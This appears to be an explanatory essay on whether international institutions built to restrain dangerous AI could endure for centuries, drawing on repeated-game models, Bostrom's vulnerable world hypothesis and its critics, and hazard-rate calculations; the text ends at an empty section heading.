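# Could Global Institutions Built Before Transformative AI Last Indefinitely?

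## Why states fail to cooperate, and what an institution can change

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would affect society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forms of it might be dangerous enough that states would want to agree not to build them. If they signed a treaty today, the knowledge of how to build such systems would remain, so the treaty would still have to hold in 2126 unless someone found a lasting technical protection. By then almost everyone who negotiated it would be dead, and some of the states that signed it might no longer exist. Arguments for building institutions before the danger appears are not evidence that the institutions would last that long.

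The obstacle to cooperation is a coordination problem, in which each party, acting in its own interest, helps bring about a result worse for all than one they could have agreed on. Two states face this problem when they race to build a dangerous system, each mainly because it expects the other to. Game theorists often reserve the term for cases in which the parties only have to settle on the same option. The usual remedy is an institution, a lasting set of rules among states that may or may not have an organisation to run it. Mearsheimer (1994) stresses in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that institutions are not a form of world government, since states themselves must choose to obey the rules they made. An intergovernmental organisation (IGO) is a body with its own permanent staff that three or more states set up by agreement. The definition in *Death of international organizations*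 (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) also requires regular meetings and a budget. Verification is how parties check that the others are keeping an agreement.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom uses "global governance" to mean the capacity to make states cooperate reliably on the gravest matters, even when they have strong reasons to defect (to break an agreement or refuse to join it for their own advantage). This capacity doesn't have to cover lesser matters or involve a treaty. Bostrom grants that a single superpower would meet the minimum requirement if it were dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. On his account, the world has very little global governance, even though it has hundreds of intergovernmental organizations.

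An institution can last in three senses: the organisation exists, states obey its rules, or the danger stays contained. One can easily be true without the others. In 1936 Germany withdrew from the conventions behind the commissions for the Elbe, the Oder and the Danube. The three commissions never met again, though nobody ever dissolved them (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020, *What kills international organisations?*). This is an extreme case of erosion, in which an institution loses its real effect through non-compliance, withdrawal, lack of funds or outdated rules, whether or not it still exists on paper. Obeying the rules may also fail to contain the danger. For example, every state might honour a ban on AI models above a certain size while researchers learned to get the same abilities from smaller ones. And a danger may stay away for decades only because nobody has worked out how to build the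 technology, not because of the treaty.

### Cooperation without a world government

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Two states each choose whether to hold back or build. If both hold back, each receives a reward R. If both build, each receives the lower punishment payoff P. If only one builds, it receives the temptation payoff T, which is higher than R, and the other state receives the lowest payoff of all. When the game is played once, each state does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and receive P, although both would have preferred R.

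Repetition changes this, because a state can now answer today's cheating tomorrow. The simplest threat is permanent retaliation: cooperate until the other side defects, then defect for ever. Magazinnik, in *Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, works through the case of two trading powers. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on the future, meaning what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. A state that keeps the agreement receives R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats receives T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

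δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

If R = 3 and P = 1, the weight on the future must be at least 2/4, or 0.5, when T = 5, and at least 17/19, or about 0.89, when T = 20. Magazinnik lists impatience as one reason for a low weight, and the chance that the game changes or ends as another. That chance matters a good deal over a century. At T = 20, even a perfectly patient state would cheat if it saw more than about a 10.5 per cent chance, each round, that the relationship would end before the next.

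Permanent retaliation is also a harsh threat, because a single mistaken accusation would end the agreement for good. Milder punishments leave room for error but deter less. At T = 20, a state that cheats gains 17 more than it would have by cooperating, and each round of punishment takes back only 2, so a punishment of fewer than nine rounds cannot deter any state, however patient. A known final round undermines cooperation even more. Nobody can retaliate after it, so both sides defect in that round. Knowing this, they also defect in the round before, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. Real states do sometimes keep treaties that have an expiry date, so this argument is better read as a warning about foreseeable end-points than as a forecast.

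How long is a "round" in real time? Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, offers a useful answer. In Fearon's version of the game time runs continuously, and a cheat profits only during the lag before the other side detects the violation and responds. The lag therefore plays the part of the round. If states discount the future at 5 per cent a year, the figures above turn into these:

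| Temptation T (with R = 3, P = 1) | Lowest weight on the future | Longest tolerable detection lag at 5% a year | Shortest punishment that can deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | about 14 years | 2 rounds |
| 10 | 0.78 | about 5 years | 4 rounds |
| 20 | 0.89 | about 2 years | 9 rounds |

Better monitoring helps sustain cooperation in the same way greater patience does, and negotiators can write monitoring into a treaty far more easily than they can make governments more patient.

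Fearon's main result is that patience can also delay agreement. States have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one. The more they care about the future, the more the better deal is worth to whoever gets it, and the longer each side will hold out. In the model, the expected delay is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so halving the rate doubles the wait. The patience that would keep an AI agreement alive for a century therefore gives its negotiators a reason to be stubborn about the terms. Fearon also points out that states have little reason to bargain seriously over deals they could never enforce. If that is right, existing treaties come disproportionately from problems where monitoring was feasible, and their record probably makes harder cases look more promising than they are.

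### When one defection is enough

All of this assumes that the victim of cheating can still retaliate. Mearsheimer notes that in military affairs the balance of power can shift fast enough for a cheat to "inflict a decisive defeat". Suppose a successful defection wins a permanent advantage, so that the cheat collects a payoff W in every later round, with W larger than R. The cheat then does better than an honest state in the first round and every round after it, so no weight on the future, however close to 1, can make honesty the better choice. Patience strengthens the incentive to cheat, because a patient state cares more about a permanent advantage.

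The other states then have to detect the attempt and stop it before it succeeds. Suppose they do this with probability d, after which everyone falls back to P, and that a successful attempt yields W from then on. A state does better by staying honest only if R is at least dP + (1 − d)W, which means that d must be at least (W − R)/(W − P). With R = 3, P = 1 and W = 20, the threshold is 17/19 again, but it is now the share of attempts that must fail, roughly nine in ten, and it doesn't depend on how patient states are. Even this only deters a state that calculates correctly. One that overrates its chances will try anyway, and the others will then have to stop it.

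Whether a lead in AI would be of this kind is an open question. Bostrom lists AI, along with biological weapons and drone swarms, as a candidate for a technology that could reward whoever used it first. If rivals could close the gap within a few years, states would be back in the ordinary repeated game with a large T, where cooperation is difficult but not hopeless. But even a temporary shift in power can change the usual effect of valuing the future. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, highlights a contrast noted by Streich and Levy. Giving more weight to the future encourages cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it strengthens a declining state's incentive to go to war now. A government that saw itself falling behind in AI, with no prospect of catching up, would be in the declining state's position.

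### What an institution adds

In the repeated game, two states could in principle watch each other and retaliate without a treaty or a secretariat. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995), a reply to Mearsheimer, argues that institutions provide information, make deals easier to reach, make commitments more credible, supply focal points and make reciprocity easier. Most of these contributions correspond to something in the model.

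Information and monitoring shorten the time it takes to detect cheating and reduce the need to plan for the worst. A government that cannot see into a rival's laboratories may start building only because it must assume that the rival has started. Inspection can remove that reason even where nobody was cheating.

A focal rule addresses a different weakness of the theory, which is that it allows many possible arrangements. The economist James Friedman showed, as the game theorists Fudenberg and Maskin report, that repetition can sustain any outcome better for all players than an equilibrium of the single game. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. States therefore need to know which arrangement they are in and what counts as breaking it. A rule such as "Do not build dangerous AI" is close to useless for this, since each government will judge danger for itself. A written limit that inspectors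 can measure lets all parties judge violations by the same standard, though advances in technology may later make AI within the limit dangerous.

Institutions can also penalize states for leaving. If leaving loses a state trade, technology or standing worth 10 units, a payoff of 20 from cheating falls to 10, and the weight states must place on the future for the agreement to hold falls from 0.89 to 0.78. The same penalty does little to deter a state that would gain a permanent advantage, because the state bears the penalty once and keeps the advantage.

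An institution does not bring force of its own. Its inspectors can raise the alarm, which helps detect violations, but states still have to stop them and must be willing to do so each time.

### Why institutions last: three views

Realists, who explain world politics chiefly by the distribution of power, expect institutions to be fairly short-lived. In Mearsheimer's version, the strongest states create institutions to keep or enlarge their share of power, and the rules have no independent effect on what states do. Institutions should therefore change or disappear when power shifts, though perhaps with a delay because governments do not reconsider their interests every day. This prediction counts against a lasting AI agreement, since transformative AI is the kind of technology that would redistribute power.

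Rational institutionalists also assume that states are self-interested, but they are more hopeful about cooperation. Institutions are hard to negotiate, so governments will keep a mediocre one as long as its benefits exceed the cost of running it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni sets out other reasons that Keohane and later writers have given for why institutions last. Officials gain expertise in the existing rules, and the rules become more useful as more states follow them. Firms and ministries make investments that depend on the rules, and adding a task to an existing body is easier than founding a new one. These are good reasons to expect an institution to survive drift and moderate disappointment, but weaker reasons to expect it to survive when a state is very strongly tempted to break the rules.

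The two camps have argued over NATO, the Western military alliance. Keohane and Martin recall that Mearsheimer forecast in 1990 that, without a Soviet threat, the United States would probably abandon the European continent and the alliance might disintegrate. By 1995 NATO was expanding. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than Keohane and Martin suggest, because Mearsheimer's 1994 article allowed that NATO might reconstitute itself around the new distribution of power. Relying on NATO as the example is also a problem because, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni complains, scholars explain its survival at length but rarely compare it with alliances that dissolved, such as the Warsaw Pact, whose members voted to end it in 1991. More than a third of the intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 no longer exist.

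Constructivists explain states' behaviour through beliefs about proper conduct. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle in which a norm emerges, spreads in a cascade and is internalised, after which governments take it for granted and seldom weigh the gains from breaking it. Such a norm would be valuable in 2126, when leaders with no memory of the original bargain would be deciding whether to keep it. But the life cycle ends at internalisation, and in *death to norms* (2012), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, a scholar admitted that constructivists had studied the birth of norms far more than their collapse. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) treats norms as open to dispute even after internalisation. Each generation would therefore need to defend a taboo on building some kind of AI.

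Organisational sociologists add that staff have careers to protect and will look for new tasks when the old ones run out. This helps explain why an organisation persists, but it is no reason to expect the danger to stay contained.

The question is practical because AI is advancing quickly. By December 2026 the strongest models can do long software tasks on their own, including ones that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. The companies that build them also use them for a growing part of their research.

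## Bostrom's 2018 argument for building institutions before the danger appears

Bostrom circulated *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as a working paper in 2018, and *Global Policy* published it in 2019. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. If somebody does, people will not be able to un-invent it.

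The paper's main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. In the imagined history, secrecy would fail because other physicists would make the same discovery, and governments could not rid the world of glass, metal and batteries before somebody destroyed a city.

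The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than 7.5 per cent of humanity.

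The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary widely. Many people and governments act largely out of self-interest, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

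A world with a black ball in its urn could therefore survive if it changed the right feature in time. Bostrom argues only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false.

### How a technology could make catastrophe likely

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by what causes the damage. With easy nuclear weapons (Type-1), destruction is so easy that a tiny minority could cause it. In "worse global warming" (Type-2b), many people each do a little harm because they have incentives to, and the total is devastating. In "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), scientists run a physics experiment that looks well worth the risk and destroy the planet by bad luck. An AI agreement among states would mostly have to deal with Type-2a, in which a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do it.

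Bostrom's example of Type-2a is "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s each superpower had enough weapons that would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker in return, and nuclear strategists widely believe that this made the Cold War more stable. That stability depended on some convenient technical facts, chiefly that nobody could reliably find submarines at sea. Bostrom imagines a world where submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroys other nuclear weapons over a much wider area, and missile launches are so hard to detect that a country cannot fire back before it is hit. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and escape almost unharmed. War could start even if neither government wanted it, because each would fear that the other will strike and realise that the other has the same fear. The incentives to use nuclear weapons are far stronger in this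 world than in ours, although the weapons are no easier to build.

The paper applies Type-2a to AI in a footnote to another nuclear example. Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had known that settling the question would take ten more years. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but would have feared that Germany would not. In the footnote, the leading developer of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, similarly has to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks.

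Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if the leader launches now, 20 per cent if the rival does, and 1 per cent if both wait five years. A leader who cannot get the rival to wait will see launching as the responsible choice, since it halves the risk. But unlike a safe first strike, the catastrophe would also hit whoever caused it. Good evidence about the danger could therefore bring the racers' interests closer together, and in that respect an AI race may be easier to govern.

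### Why milder remedies fall short

Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere, and Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. Narrower restraint makes more sense. Bostrom advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, and favours "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can delay the danger, but it does not solve the problem if defence stays much harder than attack for a long time, or for ever.

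Changing people's motives would do surprisingly little to reduce the risk from a destructive technology that anyone could use. Nobody knows how many people would have to be willing to use it before it caused a catastrophe, and the number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of willing people is a shift of only 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the risk falls by about 5 to 10 per cent, the range Bostrom suggests. Changing motives could help more when only a few governments matter. The ability to strike first without fear of retaliation would be much less alarming between states that were on terms like those of Finland and Sweden, but Bostrom does not claim to know how to bring rivals to that point.

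More specific countermeasures also have gaps. Secrecy does not prevent rediscovery, and controls on materials fail when the ingredients are widely available. Threats of punishment don't deter people who are willing to die. A developer who becomes more cautious may let a less cautious one take the lead. Bostrom still thinks it might be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as background checks for staff in some biology laboratories.

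That leaves two remedies that could work in general. The first, preventive policing, is a state's ability to intercept, with near certainty, anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The paper's extreme version is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones and AI checks the recordings as they arrive. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. But a government that polices its citizens perfectly can still launch a first strike, and may be better at mobilising for war.

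Dangers from states therefore call for the other remedy, global governance. An effective global authority could order states to dismantle their weapons, inspect them as intrusively as necessary, and perhaps keep its own arsenal to deter cheating. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once governance is effective, so nearly all the difficulty is in achieving effective governance.

### The timing argument

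Bostrom argues that if we wait for a specific threat to appear before building strong global governance, there may not be enough time to build it. Someone who accepts the argument so far might still prefer to wait, because such governance would itself be dangerous.

The main historical evidence is the Cold War. For decades both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. Eliminating most of their nuclear weapons would have reduced the danger substantially and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet they managed only limited disarmament. Bostrom grants that a greater danger might have forced an agreement, but he thinks this is an unreliable basis for the survival of civilisation, because a more dangerous technology might also create stronger temptations to defect.

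The Cold War is still only one case, and the failure to disarm has more than one explanation. In his notes, Bostrom mentions scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, who think nuclear war was very unlikely throughout the period. Governments that agreed with them had less reason to disarm, however well they could coordinate. Bostrom also concedes that states dealt successfully with damage to the ozone layer.

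The second part of the argument is that agreements take a long time. Governments have to hear why an arrangement is needed, raise objections, negotiate the terms and implement them. Holdouts and domestic opposition can add decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready, another may have changed its mind. If five states must all be willing in the same year, and each is independently willing in 60 per cent of years, all five will be willing in about 8 per cent of years, or one year in 13. With ten states, it is one year in 165. Real governments influence one another, so these invented figures probably understate the chance of agreement, but they show why the number of indispensable parties matters so much. In Fearon's bargaining model, states hold out longer for good terms when they expect a deal to last.

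There may be little warning. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how to use it to kill people. Bostrom notes that the warning time could even be negative, meaning that safeguards would have to be in place before everyone could see the danger. This might happen because the evidence leaves room for denial, or because explaining the danger in detail would teach people how to cause it.

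Let A be the time from the start of serious negotiations until an institution works, and let W be the time from when the danger is plain to everyone until safeguards must be working. In its simplest form, the argument is that serious negotiations should start before the danger is plain if the expected value of A is greater than that of W. The head start needed is A − W.

Suppose, for illustration, that governments need two years to be convinced, five to negotiate, three to bring in the holdouts and two to set up inspections, so A is 12 years. Suppose also that the warning W is three years, and that each year without protection after that carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

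| When negotiations start | Years without protection | Chance of catastrophe in those years |
|---|---|---|
| When the danger is plain | 9 | 37% |
| 3 years before | 6 | 26% |
| 6 years before | 3 | 14% |
| 9 years before | 0 | none |

Even a head start that is too short removes a good part of the risk.

Comparing averages can mislead, however. Suppose the warning is equally likely to be one year or 25. The average is 13 years, longer than the 12 needed to build the institution, so the simple rule favours waiting. But half the time the institution would arrive 11 years late, with a 43 per cent chance of catastrophe in between, so waiting carries an overall risk of about 22 per cent. A better rule would compare that risk with the costs and dangers of building early. It should also allow for the chance that the hypothesis is false, since Bostrom says the strength of the case is roughly proportional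 to the probability that the hypothesis is true. If that probability is 10 per cent, the risk from waiting falls to about 2 per cent. That is still high for a disaster on this scale, but the dangers of a powerful global authority could outweigh it much more easily.

The case for starting early depends heavily on whether visible danger speeds up negotiation. In the example with three years' warning, waiting would be safe only if the danger cut the negotiating time by three-quarters. But people who negotiate early have no visible danger to point to. If the lack of urgency made them work at a third of the speed, they would have to start 27 years ahead to do nine years' worth of work. Bostrom sees this difficulty in the case of policing, where the will to act "may never materialize" without incontrovertible evidence. The timing argument gives a reason to start early, but it does not show that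 early negotiations would make progress.

Some warning about AI has already arrived, though people disagree about how much time is left. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* collects forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In February 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2033. A 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave the same chance by 2047. A 12-year process that began in 2026 would finish in 2038, five years after the Metaculus date and nine years before the survey's. Neither date is quite the right deadline, since dangerous systems could come before AGI or some time after it.

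Governments could also try to get more warning of dangerous technologies. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply to Bostrom, Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies to identify the dangerous ones in advance. But someone might use the map to find those technologies. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, remarks that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several founders of what became the leading AI companies.

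### Building a capacity and leaving it on standby

Bostrom suggests that a state could develop the policing capacity for intrusive surveillance and rapid interception in advance, since in a bad case it might have only hours or days to respond to a threat. Until a threat appeared, the state would use this capacity far below its full extent. This is one way to prepare without living under permanent emergency powers.

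Bostrom admits that such a system, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", would make oppression more likely even if nobody intended to switch it on. As a safeguard, he proposes a design in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates, and each decision-maker sees only the information the decision requires. He also argues that starting a careful project while conditions are calm might prevent people from starting a cruder one in a panic.

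Bostrom does not work out a standby version of global governance. He comes closest in a footnote, where he observes that if one actor could impose its will on everyone else, a weak or latent form of global governance would presumably exist already. But the idea could be applied to treaties fairly easily. States could agree on a text, train inspectors and define a trigger, while leaving the main restrictions dormant until it is met. Most of the 12 years in the example above would then fall before the crisis.

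MacAskill (2026) makes a related proposal in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*. States would agree on a threshold for a rapid, AI-driven "intelligence explosion", defined by technical benchmarks and confirmed by a panel of experts. Once AI crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. A month is very little time to negotiate a treaty, so delegates would need to have done most of the work beforehand. A state that expected to lose from the restrictions would also have strong reason to deny that AI had crossed the threshold, and other members might lose interest in paying for inspectors while there was nothing to inspect.

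### What Bostrom does and does not claim

Bostrom concludes that there is a pro tanto reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He does not judge whether these changes would be desirable all things considered, and he says almost nothing about their downsides because he considers them already well known.

The hypothesis alone does not require states to use only legitimate means, so a dominant superpower would suffice. This makes it harder to cite the paper in support of treaties, because a superpower's dominance can fade and involves no agreement that other states might maintain afterwards.

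Bostrom also does not argue that global governance, once built, would last. His timing argument is only about when protection has to begin. He says that a technology against which no protection is possible would leave the world permanently vulnerable, but he does not ask whether any institution could be equally permanent. The worry that a state may change its mind while others negotiate applies just as much after everyone has signed.

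Bostrom's later work on AI is also more modest than the 2018 paper might suggest. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that companies develop AGI within a framework set by government, with shareholders from many countries and whatever international agreements prove desirable and feasible. Bostrom describes this as "basically the status quo" and does not claim strong conviction in it. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, one of Bostrom's reasons is that existing property norms have held up in practice, while newly designed governance schemes are untested. This counts against any new AI institution, however early states build it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, and warns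 that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. None of this retracts the earlier argument, which was about black balls in general, but it would be a mistake to read the 2018 paper as endorsing an AI treaty.

### Objections to creating strong global governance at all

The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post named after Bostrom's paper, complains that Bostrom looks for new benefits of governance without looking equally hard for new dangers. The complaint is fair. It doesn't refute the argument, since Bostrom offers only one consideration among several, but it is a reason not to treat the paper as a balanced assessment.

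Hanson also doubts that technology is making small groups more dangerous, because he has seen no data series that shows such a trend. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do and calculated that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles offer about the same lethality per dollar. This is decent evidence that mass destruction is not gradually becoming easier, but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery that makes it easy, which would not have to follow any trend. It is barely relevant to arms races between governments, where the danger comes from incentives.

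Hanson worries more generally that "bad cases make bad law". If one extreme and unlikely scenario can justify more governance, another can justify less, and weighing them may be very hard. Hanson also thinks existing governance copes badly with extreme scenarios, and gives the response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. The best reply is that refusing to weigh the scenarios is also a choice, and it leaves the semi-anarchic condition in place. Hanson doesn't recommend doing nothing, and suggests that the best lesson may be to improve governance capacities so that the world can have more of the benefits with fewer of the drawbacks.

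Nielsen takes the hypothesis more seriously, and imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium, where fire is practically unknown. Its inhabitants would have to learn a great deal of chemistry before they realized that a spark and a little oxygen could set the whole surface alight. Even so, Nielsen calls Bostrom's remedy an extreme solution, fit for a world in which the hypothesis is very probably true and the catastrophic technology is close. Nielsen suspects that there are other solutions. One possibility is to align markets and liberal institutions with safer technology, perhaps by taxing AI companies for the harm they cause. Another is "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks under very strong guarantees of liberty.

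These ideas might well reduce how much coercion the world needs, but they do not remove the coordination problem. A government in an AI race has a reason to leave its own companies untaxed, and a surveillance system that protects citizens from one another still has to deal with states that refuse to join. Nielsen's alternatives therefore work best as possible parts of a global agreement.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks the argument more directly. It argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes, such as vaccines and protective equipment against engineered viruses, and that fast and open progress is the best way to find them in time. One critic replied that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. Somebody may need to use a dangerous technology only once, in one place, whereas a defence may have to work everywhere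 and all the time. The essayist answered that an antidote should by definition be cheap and powerful enough to counter the threat if the two arrive together. That definition answers the objection, but leaves open whether such antidotes exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about defences because they would have to be good enough in every relevant domain. If defences in five independent domains each had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be only 59 per cent.

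The essay's stronger point is that a government with the power to prevent a catastrophe may have no motive to use it. The author notes that economists have known for centuries that farm subsidies are wasteful, yet nearly every country still has them because they benefit a small, politically active group. A surveillance state might even create pandemics to keep its position. Defenders of Bostrom reply that the paper mostly analyses such measures without recommending them, and that "effective" governance presumably means governance with the right aims. This defence saves the paper from error but makes it somewhat less useful. If governance counts as effective only when it has the right aims and achieves them, the claim that effective governance would solve the problem is close to a truism, and whether real states could build it remains open.

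Critics of the essay also suggest that strong measures could be temporary and limited to particular activities. This is the most promising reply for AI, because an inspectorate for large computing centres would need far less power than a panopticon. But it assumes that the institution would give up its powers when the danger passed, which organisations seldom do voluntarily.

Bostrom gives perhaps the most serious warning, that global governance could create a world with a "single point of failure". Today a badly governed country has neighbours that do things differently, so people can see that alternatives work better. If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal its mistakes. A global body would also be further from the people it governed, and more prone to bureaucratic sclerosis or to drifting from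 the public interest.

Spreading control among several bodies reduces the risk of capture but makes failure to act more likely. Suppose that five independent bodies must all approve any use of emergency powers, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of falling into the wrong hands. The chance that all five do is one in 100,000. But if each also has a 10 per cent chance of failing to approve a necessary action in time, the system fails to act in 41 per cent of emergencies. Durability involves a similar trade-off, because making an institution harder to dismantle improves its chances of outlasting the danger but also makes it harder to remove if the wrong people gain control.

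## How long the cooperation would have to last

An institution has to last as long as the danger it guards against. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as opening when somebody discovers how to cause the damage, and closing when protection becomes affordable or people lose the ability to build the technology. Losing that ability is a poor solution, because it would probably take a collapse, and existing weapons might survive it. States would therefore have to cooperate until someone develops a technical safeguard, until no important technology is left to invent, or, if destruction stays easier than defence, for ever.

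### Until a technical safeguard exists

A transitional institution needs to last only until a more durable safeguard replaces it. Bostrom similarly hopes that other countermeasures, or luck, may "tide us over" until robust protection arrives. For AI, the safeguard might be a reliable way of making very capable systems do what people intend, or defences strong enough to withstand a dangerous system that somebody builds anyway. A method for building safe AI would end the need for a treaty only if it added so little time or expense that no developer had much reason to skip it. If the safe version took a year longer to build, states would still need an agreement to use it.

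Suppose that each year a safeguard has a 2 per cent chance of arriving and the institution has a 1 per cent chance of failing. The probability that the safeguard arrives first is then about 2/(2 + 1), or two-thirds. Doubling the pace of safety research would raise this to four-fifths, and so would halving the institution's failure rate. Governments that doubt they can build a lasting institution can therefore partly compensate by funding safety research.

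A treaty might also delay the safeguard. If limits on AI stop researchers from studying the most capable systems, they may take longer to learn how to make those systems safe. An exemption for safety research would help, but a state could also use it as cover for building the forbidden system. Somebody also has to decide when the safeguard is good enough, and states that expect to gain from unrestricted AI will want to announce success early.

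Cooperation among a few governments may also be enough only for a limited time. Bostrom notes that some dangerous technologies might at first need special equipment and expertise, and that it could be several years before an average person could use them. Controls on a few laboratories can work during that period. Similarly, a treaty among a few governments can work while training the most capable AI takes enormous computing centres, but it may no longer contain the danger if the cost of training falls far enough.

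### Until nobody has anything important left to invent

A safeguard against one technology may be useless against the next. If any invention might be a black ball, as in Bostrom's general problem, the world would need strong governance for as long as people kept inventing. That need would naturally end at what he calls technological maturity, when economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest achievable levels.

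Nobody knows when technological maturity would come. It could take thousands of years, or AI could bring it much closer, in which case a treaty that slowed AI would also lengthen the time the world needed governing. Maturity is also a suitable end-point only for an institution that covers many technologies, since rules about AI chips would not stop a new kind of pathogen. After maturity, people would no longer discover new dangerous technologies, but the ones they had already discovered would still exist.

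### For ever

Bostrom allows that destruction might keep its advantage over defence even at technological maturity, and suggests that there may be no possible technology that protects against nuclear weapons. If the same is true of some form of AI, states would have to cooperate for as long as civilisation lasted.

The hazard rate, h, is the chance that something which has survived until now fails in the next year. If h stays constant, the chance of surviving another t years is (1 − h)^t.

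| Hazard rate per year | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

For the cooperation to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, the risk of it ending in any given year would have to be about one in 95,000. Over longer periods, even very small risks add up. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001 per cent chance of extinction every thousand years, which leaves humanity with less than a one in 20,000 chance of surviving for a billion years.

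Surviving for a century is only modest evidence that an institution's hazard rate is this low. An institution with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year has a 37 per cent chance of surviving its first century, compared with 90 per cent for one with a rate of 0.1 per cent.

People also change their minds, and Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* that later generations can alter or undo many long-term plans. A treaty that had to last forever would need the consent, or at least the indifference, of every generation, unless people handed the institution over to AI.

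### Existential security and the time of perils

The philosopher Toby Ord offers a more hopeful way to think about very long periods. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. "Existential security" means that this risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects passages on the idea from Ord's book *The Precipice*. At a steady risk of 1 per cent a century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which Ord considers a tiny fraction of what it should be able to achieve. But if people cut the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, humanity would have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord compares the total risk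 to a budget that has to cover the whole future.

The same arithmetic gives institutions worse odds, because they start from a higher hazard rate. A falling rate helps a great deal only if it starts low or falls fast. An institution with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year in its first century would have about one chance in 23,000 of lasting for ever if the rate fell by a tenth each century, and about a 13 per cent chance if the rate halved each century.

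Ord suggests that existential risk could keep falling because people can act now to reduce it in many later centuries, such as by studying the risks and building institutions to manage them. Humanity might also run out of new dangers to invent. The appeal to institutions is somewhat circular here, since it works only if the institutions last or their successors are as good.

In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview, Ord argues that natural risks must be below about one in 1,000 per century, because humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries of them. The risk has been substantially higher since the invention of nuclear weapons, and Ord calls these few centuries "the precipice". The "time of perils" hypothesis, often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk will remain high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. If the hypothesis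 is true and the later risk would stay low without the institutions, transitional institutions might be enough.

### Thorstad's criticism

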